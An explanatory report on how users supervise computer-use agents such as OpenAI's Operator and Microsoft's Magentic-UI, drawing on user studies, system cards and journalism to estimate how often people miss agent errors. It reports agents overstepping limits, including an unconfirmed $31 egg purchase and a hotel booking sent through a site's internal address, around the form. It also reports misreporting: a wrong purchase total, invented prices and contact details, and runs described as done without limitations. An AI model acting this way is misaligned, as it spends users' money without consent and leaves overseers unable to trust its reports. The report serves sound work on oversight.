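# How users check and redirect computer-use agents, and how often they miss the errors

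## What computer-use agents do, and where a user can catch an error

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a browser or desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works in the same programs and websites a person would use. The uses in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a model with this ability, include filling in online forms, updating customer records and hunting for an apartment. Agents make mistakes, and often only the user is in a position to notice them. A user who doubts a result can look through the record of the run, compare the result with another source, or have the agent redo part of the work differently.

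### The loop, and what the user sees of it

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Steelman Labs, a company that builds these agents, describes the steps in its post *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). The software captures a screenshot, often with a text version of the page. A language model reasons about this input and outputs a command, such as a click on a particular button. The software executes the command, then takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle.

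Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tests agents on office tasks. In one small example, a spreadsheet has May and June figures for paper, ink and tape, but the June total is missing. The model receives a picture of the spreadsheet and no text from the file, so it has to read the June figures (130, 52 and 18) off the picture and add them. It clicks at the pixel coordinates (210, 237), types 200, presses Enter and ends the task.

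*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent observes the computer's state only through a screenshot, and each action moves the computer to a new state, with some randomness. Partial observability matters to a user because the agent can miss information that isn't in the screenshot. For example, if a price is below the bottom edge of the window, an agent that doesn't scroll will go on without it.

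While the loop runs, the user can often watch the agent's screen live. Afterwards, the user can inspect the trace, which is the record of the run and includes the plan, the listed actions, the stated reasons and the screenshots. The user can also check the final answer, which may be a few sentences or a finished file. Some agents also pause for confirmation, asking the user to approve an action or an intermediate result. Some allow takeover, in which the user operates the browser directly mid-task.

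The live view can miss some of what an agent does. Steelman Labs reports that GPT-5.5, given a benchmark task of booking a hotel suite, read the website's source code, found the internal address that accepts bookings and sent the reservation straight there. A user watching the booking form for a wrong date could not have caught one, because the agent didn't use the form. Steelman Labs sells a different approach and so has a reason to emphasize such cases, but the research group Epoch AI found something similar in OSWorld, an older benchmark of simple desktop tasks. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and typed commands can replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

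### Four errors in one task

Suppose a parent asks an agent whether an annual zoo pass would be cheaper than day tickets for two adults and two children who go four times a year. (This example is invented, but research on Microsoft's agent Magentic-UI includes a similar task about a museum pass.) The family goes on weekends, when a day ticket costs $22 for an adult and $14 for a child. Each visit costs $72, so four cost $288. The annual family pass costs $230, which saves them $58.

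In each of the following runs the agent recommends day tickets.

| Error | What happens in the run | Four visits | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misclick | The agent clicks one row too low and reads the price of the "Family Plus" pass, which includes parking | $288 | $290 |
| Wrong source | The agent takes the ticket prices, $17 and $11, from a travel blog that is three years old | $224 | $230 |
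| Invented figure | The child price never loads, and the agent fills in $5 | $216 | $230 |
| Unstated assumption | The booking calendar opens on a Tuesday, and the agent uses the weekday prices, $16 and $10 | $208 | $230 |

If the parent saw only the final answer, they could not tell these runs apart or distinguish any of them from a correct run for a cheaper zoo. Each is a silent error, which is a wrong result with no error message or other visible sign of failure.

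A user can catch the misclick by opening the screenshot taken after the click, which has "Family Plus" at the top while the answer has "family pass". The invented $5 is harder to catch because no screenshot contains it. The user has to check each figure in the answer against the screenshots, and one who finds that the $5 is missing still doesn't know what a child pays. The agent's stated reasons may not help, because a model that makes up a price can just as easily write that the price came from the zoo's website.

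In the travel blog example, the trace shows no mistakes. The agent opened the page, read $17 and $11 correctly, and multiplied correctly. A careful user might distrust the web address, but would need an outside source, such as the zoo's own price list, to find out that prices have gone up.

The weekday prices are an exception. The screenshot shows the date, and checking the zoo's website would seem to confirm the prices, since $16 and $10 are correct for Tuesday. They are wrong here because of a fact about the family that isn't on any website. The user has to supply that fact, and catches the error only by noticing the word "Tuesday" and understanding why it matters.

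A user can check an agent's result in two ways. They can check the trace to see whether the result follows from what was on the agent's screen, or they can cross-check the result against a source the agent did not supply. People sometimes call cross-checking "cross-validation", but statisticians use that name for a different procedure, in which they fit a model to one part of a data set, measure its errors on the rest, and repeat this with other splits.

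Cross-checking is most useful when the other source is independent, meaning that its errors do not tend to coincide with the agent's. If the agent took its prices from one blog, a second blog that copied the first would agree with the agent even if the prices were wrong. Running the same agent again can also repeat its errors. For four of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, between 29% and 54% of the losses came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

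### Noticing, establishing, redirecting

Suppose the parent remembers paying about $70 last time, so the $56 a visit that the agent worked out from the travel blog looks too low. The parent has noticed that something is wrong, but still has to check the zoo's price list to find the correct price. Even then, the agent's answer stays wrong until the parent gets the agent to act on that price, through takeover or redirection. Redirection means telling a running or finished agent to use another source, method or step after noticing an error. A person can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. For example, the parent might sense a mistake but never find the real price, or find it and then watch the agent go back to the blog.

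An experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much it helps an agent to know what went wrong, rather than only that something did. When an agent failed an OSWorld task, they let it retry up to five times. In one condition it got no specific feedback. In the other, a language model playing the user pointed out where the run departed from the task's requirements.

| Model | Average success, no retries | Retries without specific feedback | Retries with specific feedback |
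| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Specific feedback helped all three models. But a real user would probably do much worse than the simulated one, because the simulator used the benchmark's own grading signals and never had to detect an error or look anything up.

### Detection rate and false alarms

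To measure how well people notice errors, researchers need to know whether each result was right and whether the user accepted it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Result is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Result is wrong** | Missed error (overreliance) | Detected error |

The detection rate is the share of wrong results that the user identifies as wrong, so it is calculated only from the bottom row. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A false alarm is a correct result that the user judges to be wrong. A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a user who rejects every result has a detection rate of 100%.

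How often each outcome occurs also depends on how accurate the agent is. If 200 of an agent's 1,000 results are wrong, a user who rejects 60% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones catches 120 errors, misses 80 and raises 80 false alarms. If the agent improves until only 20 of the 1,000 results are wrong, and the user's rejection rates stay the same, the user catches 12 errors, misses 8 and raises 98 false alarms. Nearly nine in ten rejections are then mistaken, and a user who learns this from experience has some reason to stop checking.

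### How reliable the agents are

The best agents now do very well on short office tasks. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis reported average scores of 98%, with partial credit, for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. For each of the seven models in the audit, misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the lost points. A misreading is harder for a user to catch than a misclick, because the agent goes to the right place and the only sign of trouble is a number in the answer that differs from the one in the screenshot. The agents' own reports seldom help. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent described the work as done and named no limitation.

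Various models still make click-based mistakes, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals across about 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this step-by-step grading, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which grades the end state.

Long tasks are much harder. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it scores each one on an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev reports an average of roughly 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld, so even a small chance of error at each step adds up.

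Steelman Labs reported that in July 2026 the best agent completed 20.6% of these tasks in full. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives 41.7%. Some of that rise comes from a change in the test, because Anthropic used a corrected August version of the tasks and warns against direct comparison with earlier results. Claude Fable 5, an older model, completed 36.1% on the corrected version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports further gains in computer use over Claude Opus 5, so 41.7% may no longer be the record.

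Higher figures for OSWorld 2.0 are usually partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint the agent passes. Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9%, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% as a partial score too. The gap between 77.9% and the 41.7% for fully correct runs means that a typical run gets most things right, but more than half of runs still contain an error. This makes the work hard to check. A user watching for errors live would have to watch for roughly 40 minutes per task with Astra, by OpenAI's estimate.

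A benchmark average also hides whether an agent that managed a task yesterday will manage it today. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the same OSWorld tasks repeatedly and compared two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate of Pass^k for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

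and the benchmark figure is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten has a Pass^3 of 84/120, or 70%. With GPT-5 inside a framework named Agent S3, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten tries and about 36% on all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, then, it could do the work and sometimes didn't.

Stronger models now exist, and the gap may well have narrowed. But a gap remains on Toolathlon, a related test where agents work through software tools instead of a screen. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 solved 81.5% of tasks at least once in three trials and 73.1% in all three.

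Randomness in the model's choice of words explains only part of the inconsistency. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, two smaller models became more consistent and another became less so. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%. Vague instructions also contributed. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to specify what counted as success, GPT-5's share rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The parent in the zoo example could likewise make the request more specific by adding "at weekends".

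## OpenAI's Operator in 2025: what its users caught, and how

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. It was one of the first computer-use agents the public could try, and several users wrote down what went wrong. How they found the errors is still relevant, because it depended mostly on what they already knew and what they could see. Operator's error rates are mainly of historical interest, since the agents of late 2026 are much better.

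### A remote browser and four safeguards

Operator ran a browser in an OpenAI data center instead of using the customer's own, and the customer could watch and operate it remotely, as Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent* explains. So people could use it from a phone. But many websites, including Reddit, blocked AI agents. Scrunch AI (2025) found that security services sometimes flagged Operator's requests as bot traffic and returned a CAPTCHA, which the user then had to solve.

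OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes four safeguards against mistakes. The user could take over the browser at any time, and Operator was supposed to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. It was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. It declined some tasks, including bank transactions. On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, it required close supervision in "watch mode", which paused the run whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

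In the same announcement, OpenAI encourages customers to run several tasks at once, such as ordering a mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on Hipcamp. Someone who does this can't watch both, so on sites without watch mode, the confirmation was often the only time a user would look at an action before it took effect.

### How often it erred, and how often it asked

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of how often the model made harmful mistakes. OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled likely uses, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

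- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 prompts. Five serious errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Some of the errors are also easier for users to find than others. A customer will see the wrong food on opening the bag, but a patient may not discover the misdated reminder until after missing a dose.

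OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask users for confirmation, which OpenAI estimated reduced the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the times it should have. This measure, known as recall, does not penalize unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its user would soon stop reading the requests.

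Neither figure shows how well real users respond. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user then notices that something is wrong. Let $r$ be the share of mistaken actions for which the agent asks, and $d$ the share of those requests that the user rejects. Confirmations then stop a fraction

$$r \times d$$

of the mistakes. If $r$ is 0.92, a 90% reduction requires $d$ to be about 0.98. With users who catch 60% of the mistakes put in front of them, the reduction would be about 55%. This is a rough calculation, since the two figures come from different tests and OpenAI's measure of risk may give some mistakes more weight than others. But it does suggest that the 90% estimate assumes very attentive users.

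In one sample confirmation in the system card, the user has asked Operator to delete all emails under a particular Gmail label. Operator replies that it has selected them and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. The wording would be the same if it had selected the wrong emails, so the user has to check the selection in the screenshot to catch the mistake.

Confirmations don't help users catch reading errors, because the agent takes no risky action. In one of OpenAI's tests, Operator had to find a virus genome in a public archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right letters, because it misread the screen or miscounted. A user who checked only that the agent had used the right source would have accepted all ten answers. OpenAI saw similar errors with passwords for software services and with Bitcoin wallet addresses,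 which Operator almost always read off the screen even though it could have copied and pasted them.

### Thirty-one dollars for eggs

In February 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler discovered that Operator had made a purchase without asking permission, as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and had given it access to his grocery delivery accounts without thinking about the credit cards saved in them.

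Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

The charge was $31.43, made up of $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, perhaps because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

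The phone alert was useful because it didn't depend on the agent. The card company sent it in response to the charge, so Operator misreading the checkout page could not affect the alert. Fowler also didn't have to think to check. Many people have such alerts for card payments, but few have anything similar for a missing email label or a wrong date in a calendar.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was investigating why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun to introduce stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask. A single purchase can't confirm or refute the 92% figure, but a recall of 92% means that about one risky action in twelve goes ahead without a confirmation request. Watch mode evidently didn't apply to Instacart, since Operator carried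 on after Fowler had left.

Fowler caught another error by looking at the trace. He had asked Operator to find a cheaper plan for his Comcast internet account, and it reported one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so this seemed much too low. In the browser window he saw that Comcast listed the plan at "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current one. Operator had missed the minus sign. When Fowler told it to spell out the full price with taxes and fees, it gave the right total and found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

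Fowler noticed the error, found the correct figure and successfully redirected the agent within a single task. But he noticed it only because the price was absurd. If Operator had misread the page and reported $50, he would have had much less reason to open the window.

A user who watches the live screen can sometimes catch an error before the agent gives an answer. In Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, Casey Newton saw Operator shopping in Des Moines instead of San Francisco, and took over the browser to fix it. He had to be watching to catch the error, but he didn't need to do any research, because the fact he needed was about himself, as with the weekday prices in the zoo example.

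### What Reddit users and interviewees reported

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider group of users than journalists, who watch a new product closely when they test it and write up the most striking results. The researchers searched Reddit for posts about computer-use agents, read 1,850 of them and kept 221 that described problems, which had 9,370 comments. They also interviewed 14 people who had used agents, including Operator, Anthropic's Computer Use and several Chinese products. They sorted the failures by the stage of the task where they occurred.

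| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The agent misunderstands the request or plans badly | A user asks for a spreadsheet and gets a survey |
| Action | The agent clicks the wrong thing or can't operate the page | The agent stops a long screen recording, and the user loses the footage |
| Output | The result is false or doesn't meet the user's needs | The agent opens the right university department page but then retrieves the wrong information |
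| Feedback | The agent fails to notice an error or recover from it | The agent keeps selecting the wrong spreadsheet columns, often off by one |

A user who receives a survey instead of a spreadsheet will notice at once. Output errors more often give no obvious sign, and some action errors are also hard to find if the user reads the agent's description of its actions without checking the screenshots. In one of the Reddit posts, the agent's description gave the click position as (637, 20), but the pointer went to (1274, 40). Both coordinates were doubled, which suggests that the software had the wrong scale for the screen.

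### "Should have checked Google search instead"

Zhang and colleagues quote a user, labelled P3, who corrected an agent by telling it that it "should have checked Google search instead and it's available there". They do not name the agent, describe the missing information or report whether the agent found it on the second try.

The same label appears on two other complaints. In one, an agent provided LinkedIn information and email addresses that were "entirely made up". In the other, an agent looking for flights on the 19th and 26th selected the 18th and 27th. The complaints may not all come from the same person, because the researchers reported results by post and treated the comments on a post as part of that post.

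Users needed different knowledge to catch the three errors. The wrong flight dates were visible in the trace, so a user only had to remember the request and compare it with the dates on the screen.

To cross-check the LinkedIn details, the user had to look for the profile, or email the address given and see whether the message bounced. An invented email address can look just like a real one, so the user couldn't tell which it was from the request or the agent's answer.

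To make the Google correction, the user had to know that the information existed and that Google would find it. When an agent searches in the wrong place and finds nothing, the user can't tell from that result whether there was anything to find. The words "it's available there" suggest that the user had already run the search or already knew the answer. If so, the correction can't have saved much work on that item, since the user had done the difficult part. It would be more valuable if the agent had dozens of similar items to look up and applied the correction to all of them.

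Operator seems to have searched with Bing by default. The Decoder's *Early users put OpenAI's ChatGPT Operator to the test with real-world tasks* describes two early runs in which it used Bing. But in *Operator Testing*, a tester's notes on a flight search, the agent began with Google, clicked the first link, which led to the travel site Skyscanner, and never looked at another site.

Switching an agent to another search engine can help if the first one doesn't list the right page. But the same agent still reads the results and writes the answer, so it can still misread or invent details. Users who search for themselves avoid this problem, although experiments have had mixed results on whether searching helps people judge a claim correctly.

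The flight search also shows how a poor result can go unnoticed. Operator first reported $457 as the lowest fare for a direct flight, and nothing about that fare looked wrong. After the tester added some preferences and kept probing, the agent found an alternative for $197. When the tester asked it to explain the difference, Operator repeated its latest search results.

### Fifty YouTubers

The Decoder also describes a Reddit user who asked Operator to compile a list of 50 financial YouTubers with their LinkedIn profiles and email addresses. The agent searched Bing instead of YouTube and had trouble finding a suitable spreadsheet program. The user gave up after 20 minutes and was left with a table of 18 influencers, with incorrect contact details, on an unfamiliar Office website.

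Anyone who counted the rows could see that 32 people were missing. The wrong contact details were more serious, because a user who had asked for only 18 names might have accepted the table as finished. Checking it properly would mean looking up 36 items, a profile and an email address for each person, which is most of the work the user had wanted to delegate.

For a list like this, a user could check a sample. Suppose that a third of the rows are wrong and the errors fall at random. A user who checks five rows will find at least one error about 87% of the time, since

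$$1 - (2/3)^5 \approx 0.87$$

If only one row in twenty is wrong, the same check finds an error about 23% of the time. So checking a small sample works well for spotting a worthless list, but it is likely to miss a few errors in a list that is mostly right. As agents improve, users will more often be checking lists that are mostly right.

### What these reports can't measure

Zhang and colleagues did not design their study to measure how often users make corrections like the one about Google. Their search terms included "mistake" and "fault", and they kept only posts about problems, so the sample has no successful runs for comparison. It also can't include errors that nobody noticed, such as an invented email address that a user received but never used.

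The interviews have a similar limitation. Twelve of the 14 interviewees were men, and several were software engineers or had other technical jobs. They were probably better than most people at working out what an agent had done wrong. They also described the incidents from memory, so they could not report errors they had missed at the time.

The interviews are more useful on how checking burdens users. Some people complained that slow runs and constant requests for confirmation made them feel they might as well do the task themselves. One software engineer wanted agents to ask only at critical points, and to show the context clearly when they did. Others wanted to correct an agent during a run without starting again.

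### Novices who didn't know the agent was failing

An observer can help identify what users miss. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people who had never used an AI agent before. The researchers first reviewed 102 commercial agents and sorted their advertised uses into three categories: operating other software, creating documents, and finding or analyzing information. They then chose one simple task for each category. Participants had to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on their personal or professional development.

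Each participant attempted two of these tasks over Zoom, with 20 minutes for each, and thought aloud while an interviewer watched. Of the 62 attempts, 29 used Operator and 33 used Manus, a competing agent from a Chinese startup. Manus gave a detailed log of its actions. Operator's interface was simpler, with a chat window and a small browser preview that the user could enlarge.

Participants could generally complete the tasks, and most were impressed, but the researchers identified five obstacles. Users struggled to work out what the agents could do. The agents acted without first giving users reason to trust them, and didn't adapt to how different people wanted to work. They also produced too much text for users to follow and didn't recognize their own limitations.

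Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many of those using Operator didn't realize it. Often Operator had frozen while trying to connect to a website for making slides, perhaps because the site was blocking bots, and it gave no error message. One participant said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing." Some participants blamed the website, others blamed their computer's security settings, and others thought they had made a mistake. They tried rewording their requests, which could not fix a blocked connection, and eventually the interviewer had to step in.

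Some participants looked at an agent that had stopped working and thought it was still busy, which is a more basic failure than accepting a wrong price. OpenAI had said that Operator would hand control back to the user when it got stuck, but it could do so only if it detected that it was stuck. Futurism quotes an early customer who complained that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

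The figure of 14 out of 31 counts people who ran into a malfunction, across both agents, so it is not a detection rate. It also doesn't measure how many factual errors were in the finished itineraries and budgets. The study shows that novices can miss even a complete breakdown, but not how often they do.

Some participants did spot suspicious results. One doubted a car rental price of $10 a day and wondered how the company could make any money. Another noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist. The first participant also described cross-checking the agent by planning a trip by hand first, then comparing the two plans. This gives the user an independent source to check against, but requires them to do the whole task themselves.

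More information about the run didn't necessarily help. Several participants ignored Manus's log because they cared only about the finished product. Others wanted to follow it, but the important steps were hard to find in paragraphs of similar text that went past too quickly to read. One person couldn't tell whether entries such as "clicking element" were normal or a sign of trouble, so they could have missed an error even if the log recorded it accurately.

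Participants also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Operator averaged 69.2, an acceptable score, for slide-making, the task it did worst on. Manus averaged 90.6 for the same task, although almost none of its users were ready to present the slides without editing them. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that users have checked the work or that the work is correct.

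When participants found something wrong, several preferred to start over. They didn't believe the agent could make small changes, and one observed that Manus seemed to take longer to remove a block of text than to create seven slides. Some wanted a pause or stop button. The existing takeover function also confused people. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me".

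### What replaced Operator

OpenAI changed the model behind Operator from GPT-4o to the stronger o3 in May 2025, according to Understanding AI. On 17 July it merged the product into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and announced that the Operator website would close. The new agent kept Operator's main safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, it asks permission before consequential actions and has users actively supervise tasks such as sending email. AARP notes that users can interrupt the agent and take control of the browser at any time.

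Users also continued to take over from the agent to enter passwords, as in a grocery order described in Understanding AI. An automated check, apparently meant to stop the agent from doing things the user hadn't asked for, mistakenly blocked the store's login page. The user then asked the agent to log in to the store's website, and it loaded the page. The user entered the password, and the agent ordered the groceries.

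Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, had comparable protections when its pilot began in August 2025. It asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as purchases, which gave users a chance to catch mistakes. Users could also grant or withdraw its access to individual websites, which limited where it could make them.

The newer products also make it easier to leave the agent alone. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* explains how to make a finished task repeat daily, weekly or monthly. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which it says can stay with a project for hours. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that an earlier agent mode, in OpenAI's Atlas browser, tended to stop after a few minutes. A user who returns to several hours of finished work can't catch the wrong city as it appears on the screen and has to find errors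 in the result or the trace.

OpenAI suggested that people try out ChatGPT Work on "a task you already know well", such as analyzing a budget. This is sensible, because people who know a budget well can recognize a wrong figure, as Fowler recognized an impossible internet bill. But a good result on a familiar budget doesn't show that they would catch an error in an unfamiliar one.

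## Three studies of people reviewing Microsoft's Magentic-UI

The accounts of Operator don't show how many errors people miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each, all using Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent. Participants missed many of its errors, even with an interface designed to help find them. They all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so members of the public might well miss more.

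### The agent and its controls

Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source program for studying how people and agents can share work. One language model writes a plan and hands each step to a specialized agent, such as one that operates a browser or writes code. The user can edit the plan before the run starts, pause the run, or take over the browser. The agent can also ask the user for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first.

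The developers sorted actions into three groups by whether they need the user's approval. Uploading a file always does and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model determines whether approval is needed. Like Operator's confirmations, these approvals do little to catch a misread price.

After a run, the user sees the final answer below a text trace. Each step of the plan collapses into a short summary, and an icon beside each action opens the matching screenshot. The length of a run is also a weak clue to whether it succeeded. On a benchmark of web tasks, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237, probably because the agent tried one approach after another in the runs that failed.

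Tests with a simulated user suggested that occasional human help could substantially improve Magentic-UI's accuracy. On GAIA, a set of research questions with known answers, it solved 30.3% of tasks alone and 51.9% with help from a language model playing the user, though it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each problem, while the people in the three studies had to work out for themselves whether anything was wrong.

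### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might in everyday use. They could edit the plan, intervene and try again. The researchers judged what the person and the agent achieved together.

| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 8 | – | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 1 | 4 | 5 |
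| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

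The aquarium task, which resembles the zoo example, asks how much annual passes would save a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and they still lacked the correct price, so none of them reached the right answer.

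The researchers graded generously, counting the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, although other choices would have changed the savings. For instance, ticket prices varied by day. Three participants noticed this and disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants caught this, one because Magentic-UI happened to ask and the other because they were watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

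The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and Magentic-UI consistently treated the family as non-residents. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently treated the family as residents. So a user who checked the museum answer and found it suitable could not have told from it which prices the agent would use for the aquarium.

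Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed wrong. This habit can catch an implausible answer, such as an internet plan at $13 a month, but it can miss a made-up youth ticket price that looks normal. Some people also noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna appetizer recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

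Participants still liked the system. It averaged 74.6 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, according to Mozannar and colleagues' report on the same sessions.

### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

Participants often complained that the trace was long and repetitive, especially for someone returning to a task after doing something else. The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays and tested them in a second study. They made the displays for each run by hand so they could compare the designs before writing software to generate them.

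The Flowchart display shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display is a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots. The Specification display has two lists and doesn't show the order of events. One list gives the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent has met. The other gives the assumptions the agent made where the request left a choice open, such as that the family won't bring guests to the museum.

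Participants saw finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct, replying "yes", "no" or "insufficient information". They always had access to the full trace. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
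| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These figures don't show that the Specification display is better at exposing errors. Each display came with its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors shown with Specification may have been easier to find. The numbers are also small, as the percentages for wrong answers fit 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23.

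The scoring also differed between displays. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply to both of the wrong answers shown with Citation, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. This may have raised Citation's score relative to the others. Because these replies counted as correct, none of the three percentages is strictly a detection rate.

Reviews took a long time compared with the work the agent was supposed to save. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. Their estimates averaged 7.1 to 7.7 minutes, depending on the display, and checking the answer with Specification took longer than that. The comparison is rough, because thinking aloud slowed participants down and people often misjudge how long a task will take. Still, a check that takes about as long as the task makes little sense unless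 the task is unpleasant or an error would be serious.

### How a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. Another believed the answer because the steps in the plan seemed logical.

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still give a wrong answer. In the zoo example, it could take every step the parent would take but misread a price. A summary of the steps hides this kind of error because it omits the details of how the agent carried them out.

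Knowing the process did help when the agent had skipped a step. For one question, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant rejected its answer after seeing that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. If the flowchart had included a box for that check, the participant would have had to open the reviews to see whether the agent had done it properly.

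The mere presence of evidence also persuaded some participants. One accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others opened only some of the screenshots attached to a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

With the process taken away, some participants felt lost in the Specification display and went back to the full trace to understand what had happened. Participants went back to the trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. On average they ranked Specification as their favorite display and the original Magentic-UI interface as their least favorite. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the original interface came first, because it had the most detail.

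### A new interface and more confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising features into one interface. It kept the full trace and added the lists of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence indicated it had not.

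The researchers based the check marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a green check mark. This was realistic, since a system that relies on the agent's reasoning would repeat the agent's mistakes, but it made the most visible signs of success wrong in some cases.

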